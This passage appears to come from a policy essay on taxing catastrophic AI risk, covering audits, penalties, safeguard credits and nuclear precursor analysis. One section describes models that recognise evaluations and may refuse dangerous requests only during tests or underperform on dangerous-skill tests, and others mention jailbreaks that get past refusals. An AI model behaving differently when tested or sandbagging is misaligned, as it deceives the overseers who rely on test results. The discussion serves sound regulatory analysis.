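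The audits and the letters both led people to declare more of their self-reported income. Neither changed how much they declared of the income that third parties reported, presumably because there was little evasion to deter. Higher tax rates increased evasion, but only slightly. Kleven and colleagues show that the standard model can explain these results if the chance of detection differs between the two kinds of income. An employee who hides wages has a close to 100% chance of being caught, whatever the overall audit rate.

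To check a risk charge, the regulator should first look for records held outside the company, for example by cloud companies. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a tax on the use of AI, for economic reasons rather than safety, and would have the cloud companies that run the models keep the records. These companies already collect data on how much computing each customer uses and whether it is for training or for running a model. Under the proposal, a cloud company would first check token counts from outside the model. If that failed, it would apply a standard rate based on average use, and if that failed too, it would examine the model's internal workings.

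Irwin and colleagues' scheme would work less well where the cloud company and the developer are the same firm. The combined firm would have the same duties, but its records would no longer come from a third party. Customers' invoices offer another check. A developer that bills by the token would have an incentive to overstate its token count to customers and understate it to the government, so the two figures should rarely be wrong in the same direction.

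Third parties can confirm how much a model runs, which affects some risks, and victims can report an attack. But nobody outside the company can confirm an incident inside its network, or a dangerous ability that its staff noticed and never recorded. The regulator needs audits to check for these, much as a tax authority does for a sole proprietor whose income no one else reports.

The chance of detection also depends on the auditors' budget. CBS News reported in *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds* that IRS audits brought in $6.5 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, 35% less than the year before. The agency lost almost 10,000 of its auditing and collection staff between fiscal 2024 and January 2026, and it opened 26% fewer audits of people with incomes above $400,000. Some of the lost revenue may return when lengthy audits close. A government could similarly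 weaken a risk charge by cutting the audit budget, without changing the law, and developers would notice. If budget cuts halved the chance of detection from 30% to 15%, the necessary penalty in the example would rise from $210 million to $510 million. Paying for audits from a levy on developers, outside the yearly budget, would give some protection against such cuts.

### Auditing past offenders more often

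Many American firms obeyed pollution rules in the 1970s and 1980s even though inspections were rare and fines were small. The economist Winston Harrington explained in 1988 how this could be rational. In his model, the regulator sorts firms by their record and inspects known offenders much more often. An offender that passes an inspection can return to the group that is rarely inspected.

Suppose lying saves a developer $90 million a year in charges, audits are always accurate, and the law caps the penalty at $300 million on top of the unpaid charge. If the regulator audits all developers at a rate of 10%, a developer gains an average of $51 million a year by lying (0.9 × $90 million − 0.1 × $300 million), so developers always lie. Now suppose the regulator audits 5% of the developers in good standing and 20% of those on a watch list. A developer joins the list when an audit catches it lying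 and leaves when an audit finds it honest.

| | Audit rate | Average yearly gain from lying | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good standing | 5% | $70.5 million | Lies |
| Watch list | 20% | $12 million | Tells the truth |

On the watch list, lying is still slightly more profitable than telling the truth in any single year. But a developer that tells the truth has a 20% chance each year of returning to good standing, where lying is far more profitable. Each developer is therefore honest while on the list, which is about one year in five. The regulator gets some honest reports where it previously got none, and it carries out fewer audits, at an average rate of 8%.

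Harrington's method gets as much honesty as a weak regulator can, but developers in good standing still lie, and lying in four years out of five is a poor result for catastrophic risk. They would be honest only if being listed were expensive even for those that declare their risk honestly once listed. Suppose a listed developer owed a default charge of $500 million a year, whatever it declared. An average stay of five years would cost it an extra $2 billion. A 5% chance of being listed would then have an expected cost of $100 million, more than the $70.5 million the developer gains by lying. However, a court might treat the default charge as another fine and apply the same limits to it.

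Because there are so few frontier developers, a regulator doesn't need to ration audits as strictly as the regulator in Harrington's model, but it does have to ration its specialists' time. It could visit every developer each year and use each one's record to decide how thoroughly to audit it, for example by rerunning three tests at a developer with a clean record and thirty at one that had misreported.

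### What counts as a false declaration

In the examples so far, an auditor can recognise a false declaration. A tax auditor compares declared income with bank statements, and a sulphur inspector tests a monitor against a reference gas. A regulator has no known true value to compare with a declared risk of 1 in 100,000, but it can check many of the facts used to estimate that figure.

| What the developer declares | What an auditor can compare it with | When a penalty is fair |
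|---|---|---|
| Test scores | Logs of every run, and a repeat of the test | The developer altered a score or left out the bad runs |
| Computing power and use | Cloud companies' records and customers' invoices | The figures differ by more than measurement error |
| Incidents | Server logs, victims and staff | The developer left out an incident it knew about |
| Safeguards in operation | Inspection of the live system | A safeguard was missing or covered less than declared |
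| How many groups would attempt an attack | Other experts' opinions | The developer hid evidence or did not believe its own figure |
| The final probability | Other estimates | The same |

The first four rows concern facts, so punishing a developer for misstating them raises no special difficulty. The regulator can calculate the sum evaded without knowing the true probability, by putting the correct input into the same published formula and taking the difference. If a corrected test score raises the estimate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 40,000, the expected harm of the invented model rises from $10 million to $25 million. The developer has evaded $15 million, and the penalty is a multiple of that.

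Regulators should not punish developers for poor judgement. Ziosi and colleagues attribute the lack of stable scientific consensus on frontier AI to the pace of change. If a panel of five competent experts can give risk estimates from 1 in a million to 1 in 50, a developer that estimates 1 in 100,000 has not shown bad faith. Fining developers for estimates far from the panel's average would encourage them to copy the panel, and the regulator would lose any information they had that the panel lacked.

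Tax law sometimes penalises judgements. An American taxpayer, for example, can face a penalty for claiming that a donated painting is worth at least one and a half times its correct value. Similar paintings sell at auction, so experts' valuations stay within some range. But for AI risk, the permitted range would have to be so wide that a developer could halve its risk estimate, and therefore its bill, and still be within it.

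The law can punish one kind of judgement, an estimate that the developer does not believe. A regulator can't look up the true probability, but it may find a second estimate in the developer's files. A developer might declare 1 in 100,000 to the regulator while its board papers use 1 in 5,000. The German banks that understated default risk left similar evidence, since they charged more interest on the same loans. The US Supreme Court made the same distinction for investors in 2015. A sincere opinion in a company's share prospectus is not a false statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong, but the company may be liable if it did not hold the opinion, or if it made the opinion misleading by leaving out facts.

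If a company can be punished because its internal risk estimate is higher than the one it declared, it has a reason to stop writing such estimates down. Staff might keep their worries out of emails, and managers might avoid asking for a number. The law could reduce this problem by requiring developers to record an internal estimate and the reasons for it before each release, and by treating a missing record as a violation. It should also protect disagreement. If one engineer writes that the risk is 1 in 100 and the company declares 1 in 10,000, the difference does not prove that the company lied, provided it passes on the engineer's view with its own.

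Some items fall between fact and judgement. A team that spends a month finding the best prompts and tools for a model will get higher scores on a hacking test than a team that spends an afternoon, and both can report their scores truthfully. The regulator can set a minimum effort in advance, such as 200 hours of work by qualified staff on a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests. Whether a team made enough effort then becomes a question of fact, because an auditor can count the hours.

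Even where true values exist, telling fraud from error is hard. The Government Accountability Office, a congressional watchdog, first estimated losses from tax fraud in *Tax Fraud* (2026), putting them at $116–304 billion a year. The head of the IRS objected that the report's definition of fraud was too broad and included ordinary mistakes, according to Caitlin Reilly's *Tax fraud could cost US more than $300 billion annually, GAO finds*. A risk charge should therefore not require proof of fraud for every correction. Any wrong input should lead to repayment with interest, a careless one to a moderate fine, and a deliberate one to the full multiple.

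### A test passed by temporary behaviour

An accurate test result can still mislead. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had installed software in its diesel cars that detected emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software, and some emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides on the road. Nobody had falsified the readings from the official tests. Researchers discovered the discrepancy by fitting portable instruments to cars and driving them on ordinary roads.

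AI models that can recognise a test, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, create a similar problem. Advanced models often have this ability, and some have written in their reasoning that a task looked like a test. Such a model might refuse dangerous requests during a test and comply with them later, or do worse than it could on a test of dangerous skills. It is still uncertain how often this changes the results, but repeating the test would not reveal it.

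Blame is harder to assign to an AI developer than it was to Volkswagen. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software that cheated emissions tests, and prosecutors could prove their intent. A model can learn in training to behave better when tested without anyone at the company wanting it to. If the developer didn't know, a fine would punish bad luck. The regulator should still correct the charge, because the risk is real whoever caused it, but penalize only developers that knew and stayed silent or avoided finding out.

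Developers can check in several ways whether a model behaves differently when tested, and the law could oblige them to report the results. They can count how often the model's written reasoning mentions a test, make a test more realistic and see whether the score changes, or compare tests with real use. Suppose a model helps with 2 of 1,000 dangerous requests in tests, but logs from ordinary use show that it helped with 30 of 1,000 similar ones. The estimate should then use 3%, not 0.2%, and raise the chance of misuse accordingly. Because these logs contain customers' private data, an independent evaluator would have to take the sample under confidentiality rules.

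One of these signs, a model mentioning tests in its reasoning, is easy to remove. A developer can train the model to stop mentioning them, but this may leave the behaviour in place. Auditors therefore need to know what the developer rewarded in training as well as what the final model writes. Deliberately training away the evidence would be close to Volkswagen's emissions cheating and deserves the same treatment. Volkswagen pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017 and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, and some of its employees went to prison.

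### Penalties in current law

None of the main AI safety laws imposes a charge on risk, so their penalties were not designed to deter developers from evading one. The penalties do show how heavily legislatures have been willing to penalize developers. The last column gives the chance of detection above which lying would lose a developer money on average, assuming that lying saved it $90 million and that, if caught, it had to repay that amount and pay the maximum fine.

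| Law | Maximum fine | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 99% |
| New York's RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | 99% |
| New York's RAISE Act, later violations | $3 million | 97% |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 9%, for a developer with $30 billion in turnover |

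The American fines would barely affect whether a developer understates risk. Even if a false figure appeared in ten documents and a court counted ten violations, the fine under SB 53 would be $10 million, and lying would cost more than it saved only if the chance of detection were above 90%. A fine based on turnover grows with the company, and the EU's would be large enough to deter lying if the regulator audited every year and proved a lie 30% of the time. But turnover only roughly tracks how much a developer could save by lying. A developer with a very dangerous model and few sales could save far more than a fine of 3% of its turnover.

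The wording of these laws is more useful than the size of their penalties. SB 53 forbids a developer to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models, but exempts statements made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. This is close to the distinction between false inputs and poor judgement. The EU Act lets the European Commission fine developers of general-purpose models that intentionally or negligently supply incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a request. A law on risk charges could combine the two, penalising developers for false facts if they were at least negligent, but for wrong estimates only if they acted in bad faith.

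Whistleblowers could raise the chance of proof more than any audit, because employees know which test runs the company discarded and what its managers privately believe. SB 53 protects certain employees from retaliation and requires large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel, but offers no reward. The IRS pays informants 15–30% of what it collects in large cases. At those rates, an informant would receive $135–270 million of the $900 million the government would collect in the example with a 10% chance of detection. If such a reward raised the chance of detection from 3% to 15%, the necessary penalty would fall from $2.9 billion to $510 million.

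Rewards on that scale also attract weak or false claims, and a well-paid engineer might wait a few years for the unpaid charges to build up before reporting them. The government could limit weak or false claims by paying only for documents or other evidence it can check, and limit delays by lowering the reward for people who wait. A smaller reward might work nearly as well, since many employees who fear a catastrophe would come forward if they were protected and their legal fees were covered.

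## How much credit to give for safeguards

A truthful declaration of what a model can do is not enough to set the charge, because the harm also depends on how well the developer prevents misuse. Assume that the invented model's expected harm is $100 million a year without safeguards. For $2 million a year, the developer could add a filter, a separate program that reads each conversation and blocks dangerous ones. The filter would stop nine out of ten attackers.

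If the government charges for raw capability, the developer owes $100 million with or without the filter, so the filter only adds to its costs. It can lower its bill only by making the model less capable or withdrawing it. A charge on residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards are counted, would fall to $10 million, and the developer would gain $88 million by buying the filter. The $90 million reduction is the safeguard credit. The charge base is

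residual expected harm = expected harm without safeguards × probability that all the safeguards fail.

If the developer adds a second safeguard that also fails 10% of the time, the residual harm is $100 million × 10% × 10%, or $1 million, provided the two fail independently.

The 10% has to be a rate per attacker, not per request. If a filter misses one dangerous request in ten and an attacker tries 20 times, the chance that at least one request gets through is about 88%.

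### Safeguards that fail together

Nuclear engineers have the same problem with backup equipment. If each of two pumps fails 1 time in 100, both should fail together 1 time in 10,000, but a flood or a maintenance mistake can stop both at once. Since the 1970s, engineers have used the beta-factor method to allow for this. They call the share of a component's failures that have a common cause β, and assume that such a cause disables every component. If each component fails with probability Q, then

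P(both fail) = βQ + [(1 − β)Q]².

If Q is 10% and β is 30%, common causes contribute 3% and separate failures contribute 7% × 7%, or 0.49%. The total is 3.49%, so the charge is about $3.5 million.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Chance that both safeguards fail | Charge |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | $1 million |
| 10% | 1.8% | $1.8 million |
| 30% | 3.5% | $3.5 million |
| 50% | 5.3% | $5.3 million |
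| 100% | 10% | $10 million |

Adding safeguards helps very little once most of the remaining risk comes from failures with a common cause. With β at 30%, a third safeguard of the same quality lowers the charge only from $3.5 million to $3 million, and adding more can't lower it any further. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the extreme case of ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together 1 time in 10 billion, and the charge on the invented model would be one cent. If they are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together 1 time in 10, and the charge would be $10 million.

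Engineers can estimate β from records of pumps and valves that broke down together, but AI developers have no comparable records. β is likely to be higher for AI misuse than for equipment, because attackers look for weaknesses that defeat several safeguards at once and can tell others what they find.

Dung and Mai checked seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended against seven conditions under which such techniques might fail. Three techniques that suit today's training methods, including training on human ratings and training on another AI's ratings, had five of the seven failure conditions in common. All three would fail, for example, if judging an answer were about as hard as producing it. The comparison is theoretical and exploratory, and it leaves out monitoring, but it suggests that a regulator should give more credit for a second safeguard when it differs in kind from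 the first.

Suppose a developer with one filter owes $10 million. It could add a second filter built from the same model, which would share 80% of its failures with the first, or identity checks on users, which would share 5%. Either addition would fail 10% of the time by itself. The second filter would lower the charge to $8 million, and the identity checks would lower it to $1.4 million.

A regulator can avoid guessing β by having testers attack all the safeguards at once, and should give only as much credit as the results support. If 300 testers work independently and none gets through, the safeguards' true failure rate could still be about 1% at 95% confidence. That would justify cutting the charge to $1 million. Cutting it to $100,000 would take about 3,000 testers with the same result.

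### What tests and safety cases can establish

Safeguards have improved unevenly. In a 2024 evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, which Halstead and Righetti cite, simple techniques for bypassing refusals made models comply with 90–100% of harmful requests. By August 2026 some defences were much stronger. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that protection varies greatly by company and kind of danger, and that testers could still defeat some safeguards quickly and cheaply.

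The leaderboard measures a safeguard's strength by the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, a reliable way past a model's refusals on a whole subject. Where the testers found none, it gives a minimum cost rather than treating the safeguard as unbreakable. Because safeguards can work better against some dangers than others, a regulator should work out the credit separately for each. If half of the invented model's expected harm came from biology and half from hacking, and its safeguards failed 1% of the time on biology and 90% on hacking, its developer would owe $0.5 million for biology and $45 million for hacking, or $45.5 million in total.

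*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) estimates how strong safeguards would need to be for a model that can carry out a whole cyberattack by itself. It multiplies the harm from public access by an exposure factor, which is 1 for a public service, less than 1 for restricted access and possibly more than 1 for open weights. To keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, exposure would have to fall to about 1.5% of the public level, which implies that public access would add about $67 billion of harm a year.

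At that scale, whether the model stays within the limit depends on how correlated its safeguards are. Two safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would leave about $0.7 billion if they were independent, but $2.3 billion if 30% of their failures had a common cause. Anterola and colleagues chose most of their inputs themselves and call the results illustrative. They also acknowledge that the weakest evidence in their model is for the effect of release conditions, which a safeguard credit would depend on.

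A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) uses one to connect test results to risk for an imaginary developer whose model could help novices cause large-scale harm. Testers measure how long it takes to get past the safeguards. Experts estimate how many novices try each year, how long each would persist, and how likely success is after a given amount of work. Safeguards make the work take longer, so more people give up before they succeed. The calculation multiplies the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage, as SaferAI's does, but averages the chance of success over the different lengths of time people persist.

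Suppose ten people a year try to carry out an attack with the invented model, and half give up after three months and half after twelve. Without safeguards, the model adds 1 in a million to each person's chance of success after three months' work and 19 in a million after twelve. The average is 10 in a million, which for ten people gives the usual 1 in 10,000 a year and the $100 million charge. Now suppose safeguards delay each attacker by nine months. The less patient half give up before doing any useful work and the others have only three months left for it, so the charge falls to $5 million. But if the more patient half would persist for 21 months, they would still get twelve months of useful work, and the charge would be $95 million. The credit therefore depends as much on a guess about attackers' patience as on the tests.

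Clymer and colleagues describe their calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. They add that this kind of safety case is hard to make for attacks that need only a few requests or happen faster than a developer can respond.

The argument itself may also be wrong. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) proposes stating the confidence in a safety case's main claim as a probability, which a regulator could use to set the charge. If the regulator was 90% sure that the invented model's safeguards left $1 million of expected harm, and thought they might otherwise do nothing, leaving $100 million, the charge should be 0.9 × $1 million + 0.1 × $100 million, or $10.9 million. Even at 99% confidence it would be about $2 million.

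Such confidence is hard to reach. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* warns that a strong main claim needs extremely strong supporting claims, and that simple ways of combining them often assume independence without good reason. If the case needed ten independent claims to be true, each with a 95% chance, the chance that all ten were true would be about 60%, and the charge would be about $41 million.

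### GovAI's survey on ways of releasing a model

In the first wave of GovAI's survey on computer worms, Halstead and Righetti also asked respondents how three release policies would affect the chance of a worm doing more than $10 billion of damage, assuming AI could help moderately skilled hackers write elite exploits.

| Policy | What respondents had to assume | Their main doubts |
|---|---|---|
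| Open weights | Anyone can download the model, which has no safeguards | This was the point of comparison |
| Guarded access | People can use the model only through the company's service, which refuses to help with exploits. Five testers find no universal jailbreak in a week, but ten find one within two months | Skilled attackers would get past the safeguards or steal the weights, and companies can't easily tell attackers from researchers |
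| Early access for defenders | The public gets the guarded service, while four large software companies and three vetted groups of bug hunters get an unrestricted version. After four months the weights become open | Four months may be too short to fix enough flaws, and open release then undoes much of the benefit |

The median expert and the median superforecaster both thought that guarded access and early access for defenders would lower the risk compared with open weights. Respondents disagreed widely about how much, and some expected only a small effect. Several thought guarded access would mainly stop less skilled attackers. Some said that required adversarial testing of safeguards sometimes amounts to "safety-washing". The survey therefore supports giving some credit for guarded access, but it had only 21 respondents, and they disagreed too much for it to determine the amount.

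It may also have made guarded access look better than it would be in practice. Respondents had to assume that no open model was better than the best one from August 2024, so attackers stopped by the safeguards could not switch to a better open model. Halstead and Righetti themselves cite an estimate that open models are about six months behind the frontier, and point out that attackers can switch to them.

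Under the Shapley division of risk, a developer would not need to lose its credit when an unguarded rival appears. Suppose the invented model has a rival with the same abilities and open weights, and attackers could use either one to cause $100 million of harm. If neither model had safeguards, each developer would pay $50 million. If the first developer's safeguards would leave only $1 million of harm in a world without the rival, it would pay $0.5 million and the rival's developer would pay $99.5 million. The safeguards would not reduce the total harm while the rival was available, but nearly all of the charge would fall on the developer whose model attackers were using.

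Early access for defenders should earn credit only for the flaws they fix, because delaying an open release by four months mostly just delays the harm by four months. If the charge at release, covering all future years, were $500 million, and defenders fixed enough flaws in time to prevent a tenth of the harm, the credit would be $50 million.

### How bank rules and carbon markets credit mitigation

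Banking regulators have long had to decide how much to trust a bank's protection against its own losses. Basel II let banks that modelled their operational risk (the risk of losses from causes such as fraud and system failures) hold less capital if they had insurance. The reduction could not exceed 20% of the capital required for that risk. The insurer needed a strong credit rating, and the policy needed an initial term of at least a year. The reduction shrank as the policy neared its end and was zero for the last 90 days. The Basel Committee abandoned this modelling approach in its 2017 reforms.

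A flat 20% cap on credit would be a mistake for a risk charge. The hypothetical model's developer would pay at least $80 million, so it would have no financial reason to remove more than a fifth of the risk. Even a 90% cap would give it no financial reason to add a second safeguard. A low cap does less harm for banks, because insurance pays for losses after they happen, while a good filter prevents them. The gradual expiry of credit is more useful, because evidence about safeguards also goes out of date.

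Carbon offsets show the risk of basing credit on a forecast that the seller influences. A forest project earns credits for the difference between the tree loss forecast without the project and the actual loss. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the project, and a higher forecast gives the seller more credits. In 2024, Benedict Probst and colleagues reviewed earlier studies and estimated that less than 16% of the credits from the projects examined represented real reductions in emissions.

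An AI charge could repeat this mistake if it started from a standard figure and subtracted the reduction each developer claimed. Suppose the standard charge is $100 million, and the true expected harm is $100 million without safeguards and $60 million with them. A developer that claimed the harm without safeguards would be $160 million could also claim a $100 million reduction and pay nothing. If the regulator instead estimates the residual harm directly, the developer pays $60 million and can't lower its charge by exaggerating how dangerous the model would be without safeguards.

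### Conditions for credit

Credit for a safeguard should depend only on how well it works in the system people use. A safeguard can do well in laboratory tests and still leave gaps in coverage. If 5% of attackers reach the invented model through a business partner's app that lacks the safeguards, and the safeguards fail 1% of the time for everyone else, the charge is $5 million + $0.95 million, or about $6 million instead of $1 million. It would be higher if attackers learned which app to use. Anterola and colleagues list the evidence that auditors would need, including how often identity checks accept the wrong people, how often attackers evade monitoring or take over accounts, and how secure the weights are.

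The credit should also expire unless the developer renews the evidence. Clymer and colleagues recommend testing safeguards continuously after release, because many more people then look for weaknesses. A regulator could give full credit for three months after a test, then reduce it evenly to zero over the next six. With a $90 million credit, a developer that never tested again would pay at a yearly rate of $55 million after six months and $100 million after nine.

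If the safeguards fail, the developer should get no credit for them from the day of the failure until it repairs them or suspends access. In the safety case that Clymer and colleagues describe, the hypothetical developer has a month to correct a dangerous deployment. In their simulation, risk crossed the limit three months after somebody found a universal jailbreak. For the invented model, 30 days without the safeguards would add about $8.1 million to a $1 million charge, and five days would add about $1.4 million. The developer would therefore have a reason to act quickly, but also a reason to hide the failure. The regulator could discourage concealment by treating it as a false declaration and charging less for failures that developers report themselves.

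Safeguards that users can strip from released weights should earn no credit. Developers can't recall those weights to fix a flaw, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that open-weight models currently lack effective safeguards against misuse. A developer might deserve some credit for leaving dangerous material out of training, but only if tests showed that others couldn't easily put it back.

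At the odds assumed earlier, theft of the invented model's weights adds another $100 million of expected harm. Refusals and filters don't reduce that harm, so even if they cut the expected harm from ordinary use to $1 million, the developer would owe $101 million. Halving the chance of theft would then save the developer $50 million, while improving the filters further could save at most $1 million.

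### The Catastrophic Risk Index and the problem of checklists

One proposal would price safety practices without estimating how often each safeguard fails. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026) suggests that developers issue catastrophe bonds. Investors would put money into a fund and receive yearly payments from the developers, but lose some or all of their money if a defined AI disaster happened. Each developer would pay a base rate plus a surcharge set by its score in a Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent, audited rating of its safety practices. An industry consortium or a standards authority could build the index from the work of evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research.

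AI Frontiers expects yearly payments of 10–14% of the fund. If five developers each paid about $10 million, the fund would be $350–500 million. Investors can't lose more than they put in, so the payments would reflect only a tiny part of the expected harm from a $1 trillion disaster. If the index moved a developer's rate between 10% and 14% on a $100 million share, the safest developer would pay $4 million a year less than the riskiest. That might pay for better record-keeping, but it is much less than the $99 million credit that two independent safeguards would earn under a charge.

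A regulator could still use the index to set credits under a full charge. The objection is that developers would then spend money on earning points rather than on improving safety. Suppose the index took $5 million off the charge for each approved practice, such as having a filter, a reward scheme for reported flaws or a written emergency plan. A developer could adopt five practices for $1 million each and cut its charge by $25 million, regardless of their effect on safety. But spending $5 million to reduce its filter's failure rate from 10% to 2% would save it nothing, because it already has the points for having a filter. A charge based on the measured failure rate would fall from $10 million to $2 million, so the improvement would save more than it cost.

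Measured rates have drawbacks too. Developers can tune a filter to the kind of attack testers use. Auditors can also check whether an emergency plan exists far more cheaply than they can measure how often a filter fails. Some useful practices, such as rehearsing a response to stolen weights, have no failure rate that anyone could measure before an emergency. Cyber insurers face a similar choice when they ask customers to fill in security questionnaires.

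A cap like the one in Basel II makes more sense for these practices than for safeguards that testers can attack. The regulator could take at most, say, 10% off the charge in total for practices whose effect it can't measure, and base the rest of the credit on test results. A perfect checklist would then cut the charge for the invented model without any tested safeguards from $100 million to $90 million.

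## Near misses as a check on earlier estimates

Most years will pass without a catastrophe, which gives a regulator only weak evidence about whether the risk estimate behind a charge was right. If a model has a yearly probability p of causing a catastrophe, the chance of getting through n model-years without one is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%, which is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A hundred model-years without a catastrophe therefore rule out yearly risks above about 3% at that confidence level. Ruling out risks above 1 in 10,000, the figure for the invented model, would take about 30,000 model-years, or three centuries with a hundred such models in use at once.

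A period without a catastrophe reduces the weight of the highest risk estimates. The panel of five experts gave estimates from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 50 a year, and the arithmetic mean produced a charge of $4.2 billion. At 1 in 50, the chance of 100 model-years without a catastrophe is only 13%, so after such a period Bayes' rule cuts that expert's weight from 20% to about 3%. The charge falls to $911 million, and after 1,000 model-years without a catastrophe it falls to $144 million. Even then, the record hardly helps to choose between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000,000.

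The calculation also assumes that every model is equally dangerous. A new model with capabilities its predecessors lacked has no track record, and their years without incidents are weak evidence about its risk.

A regulator can learn faster from precursors, events that went part of the way to a catastrophe. Nuclear regulators have used them to check risk estimates since 1979.

### How nuclear engineers score a near miss

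In 1978 a committee that had reviewed the *Reactor Safety Study* urged the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to apply the same kind of analysis to real incidents. The NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor Program the next summer, soon after the accident at Three Mile Island, where part of a reactor's core melted. The law already required plants to report events such as the failure of a safety function, so the analysts had a supply of cases from the start (Sattison 2004, *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*).

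The analysts run each case through an event tree, marking whatever broke as failed and giving the other safety systems their ordinary failure rates. This gives the chance that the event would have ended in damage to the reactor core, which the NRC calls the conditional core damage probability. If the emergency cooling fails 1 time in 100, a broken cooling pipe has a conditional core damage probability of 1 in 100, even when the emergency cooling works and the plant comes to no further harm.

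A safety system can also be out of order while nothing else goes wrong. If inspectors find that emergency cooling was broken for a tenth of a year, analysts work out how much that raised the chance of core damage. If a pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years, the increase is 0.1 × 1/1,000, or about 1 in 10,000.

NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) classifies an event as a precursor if it scores at least 1 in 1,000,000, with a higher threshold for some reactor shutdowns. Precursors scoring at least 1 in 10,000 are important, and those scoring at least 1 in 1,000 are significant and are reported to Congress. NRC (1999) listed among its goals having no more than one significant precursor a year. Plants filed 165 reports in 2024, and a first screening removed 141 of them. Nine of the remaining 24 were precursors, according to NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor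 Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025).

To estimate how often cores are damaged without waiting for an accident, the analysts add up the scores and divide by the reactor-years of operation. If 50 precursors scored 1 in 1,000 each over 100 reactor-years, the scores would add up to 0.05, and the estimate would be one damaged core in 2,000 reactor-years.

### The first estimate and the industry's reply

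Minarick and Kukielka (1982) were the first to do this on a large scale, in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*. They reviewed about 19,400 event reports from 1969 to 1979 and found 169 precursors, of which 52 scored about 1 in 1,000 or more. They estimated 1.7 to 4.5 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years. That is 34 to 90 times the frequency the *Reactor Safety Study* had given for a core melt, which was about 1 in 20,000 reactor-years, or 0.05 per 1,000. A melt is worse than severe damage, which may explain part of the gap.

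Three events made up most of the total. Three Mile Island scored 1 because its core was actually damaged. A cable fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama scored 0.39, and a light-bulb mishap that cut power to instruments at Rancho Seco in California scored 0.25. These add up to 1.64, which over the period's 432 reactor-years is 3.8 per 1,000 reactor-years. According to the study's preface, the estimate could be two or three times too low or up to a hundred times too high.

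The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's own safety body, replied within months that the estimate was thirty times too high. Dividing by thirty gives 0.06 to 0.15 per 1,000 reactor-years, close to the *Reactor Safety Study*'s estimate. *Interim Research Information Letter 136* (Minogue, 1983), a memo by the NRC's head of research, describes questionable steps that produced part of the reduction. The institute counted reactor-years into 1982 without adding the precursors from the extra years, and it gave credit for repairs that plants made after Three Mile Island and other accidents. Both steps lower a figure that was meant to describe the 1970s.

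The institute's other, stronger objections were that the study's event trees did not match the plants' real equipment and gave operators too little credit for improvising. The effect is easiest to see in the Browns Ferry fire, which both sides analysed with similar trees. The figures come from *Independent Review of NUREG/CR-2497* (Basin, Erdmann and colleagues, 1983), written by the company whose staff had done much of the original study.

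| After the Browns Ferry fire | Minarick and Kukielka | The industry's institute |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing high-pressure cooling water | 100% | 5% |
| Chance of being unable to lower the reactor's pressure | 25% | 6% |
| Chance of losing low-pressure cooling water | 10% | 1% |
| Chance of severe core damage | 39% | Under 0.4% |

The two teams analysed the same fire afterwards, using the plant's records, and their estimates differed by a factor of about a hundred. Basin and colleagues drew a more detailed tree, showing how the crew could have restored the water supply with spare pumps or a neighbouring reactor's equipment, and concluded that it would have produced a third estimate. The gap was wider for Rancho Seco, where the institute put the chance below 0.04% and the study put it at 25%.

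### Counting the same accident twice

The addition was also flawed. Suppose 100 precursors happen, each with a 1% chance of ending in an accident, so we expect one accident. Scoring each precursor at 1% gives the correct total of 1, and counting the accidents also gives 1 on average. But scoring the accident at 1 and the 99 near misses at 1% each gives 1.99, almost twice the correct figure. Minarick and Kukielka made this mistake when they scored Three Mile Island at 1 and then added the near misses.

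Basin and colleagues mention one remedy, scoring only the early part of the Three Mile Island accident and treating the rest as something that might have gone differently. If the early part had scored 0.25, as Rancho Seco did, the three largest events would have come to 0.89/432, or 2.1 per 1,000 instead of 3.8.

Three Mile Island also affected the estimate indirectly. The study used just eight events, including Three Mile Island and Rancho Seco, to estimate how often a plant's backup water supply fails. Counting those two accidents raised the scores of other events in which a plant had to rely on that supply. The study's estimated failure rate was 1.1 in 1,000, compared with the 2 in 10,000 the institute preferred and the 4 in 100,000 used in the *Reactor Safety Study*.

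The study's trees also began from only four kinds of event, such as a loss of outside power, and analysts had to draw new trees for some incidents that fitted none of the four. With these limits in mind, Minogue thought the programme was most reliable for identifying dangerous sequences of events and least reliable for estimating the total frequency, because each further step along a tree rests less on observation and more on calculation.

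He found the total compatible with the plants' own risk assessments, which averaged about 0.3 per 1,000, if he left out the three largest events, assuming that repairs had prevented a repeat. Leaving them out is reasonable for a forecast, but it removes the most informative evidence for judging whether a past estimate was right.

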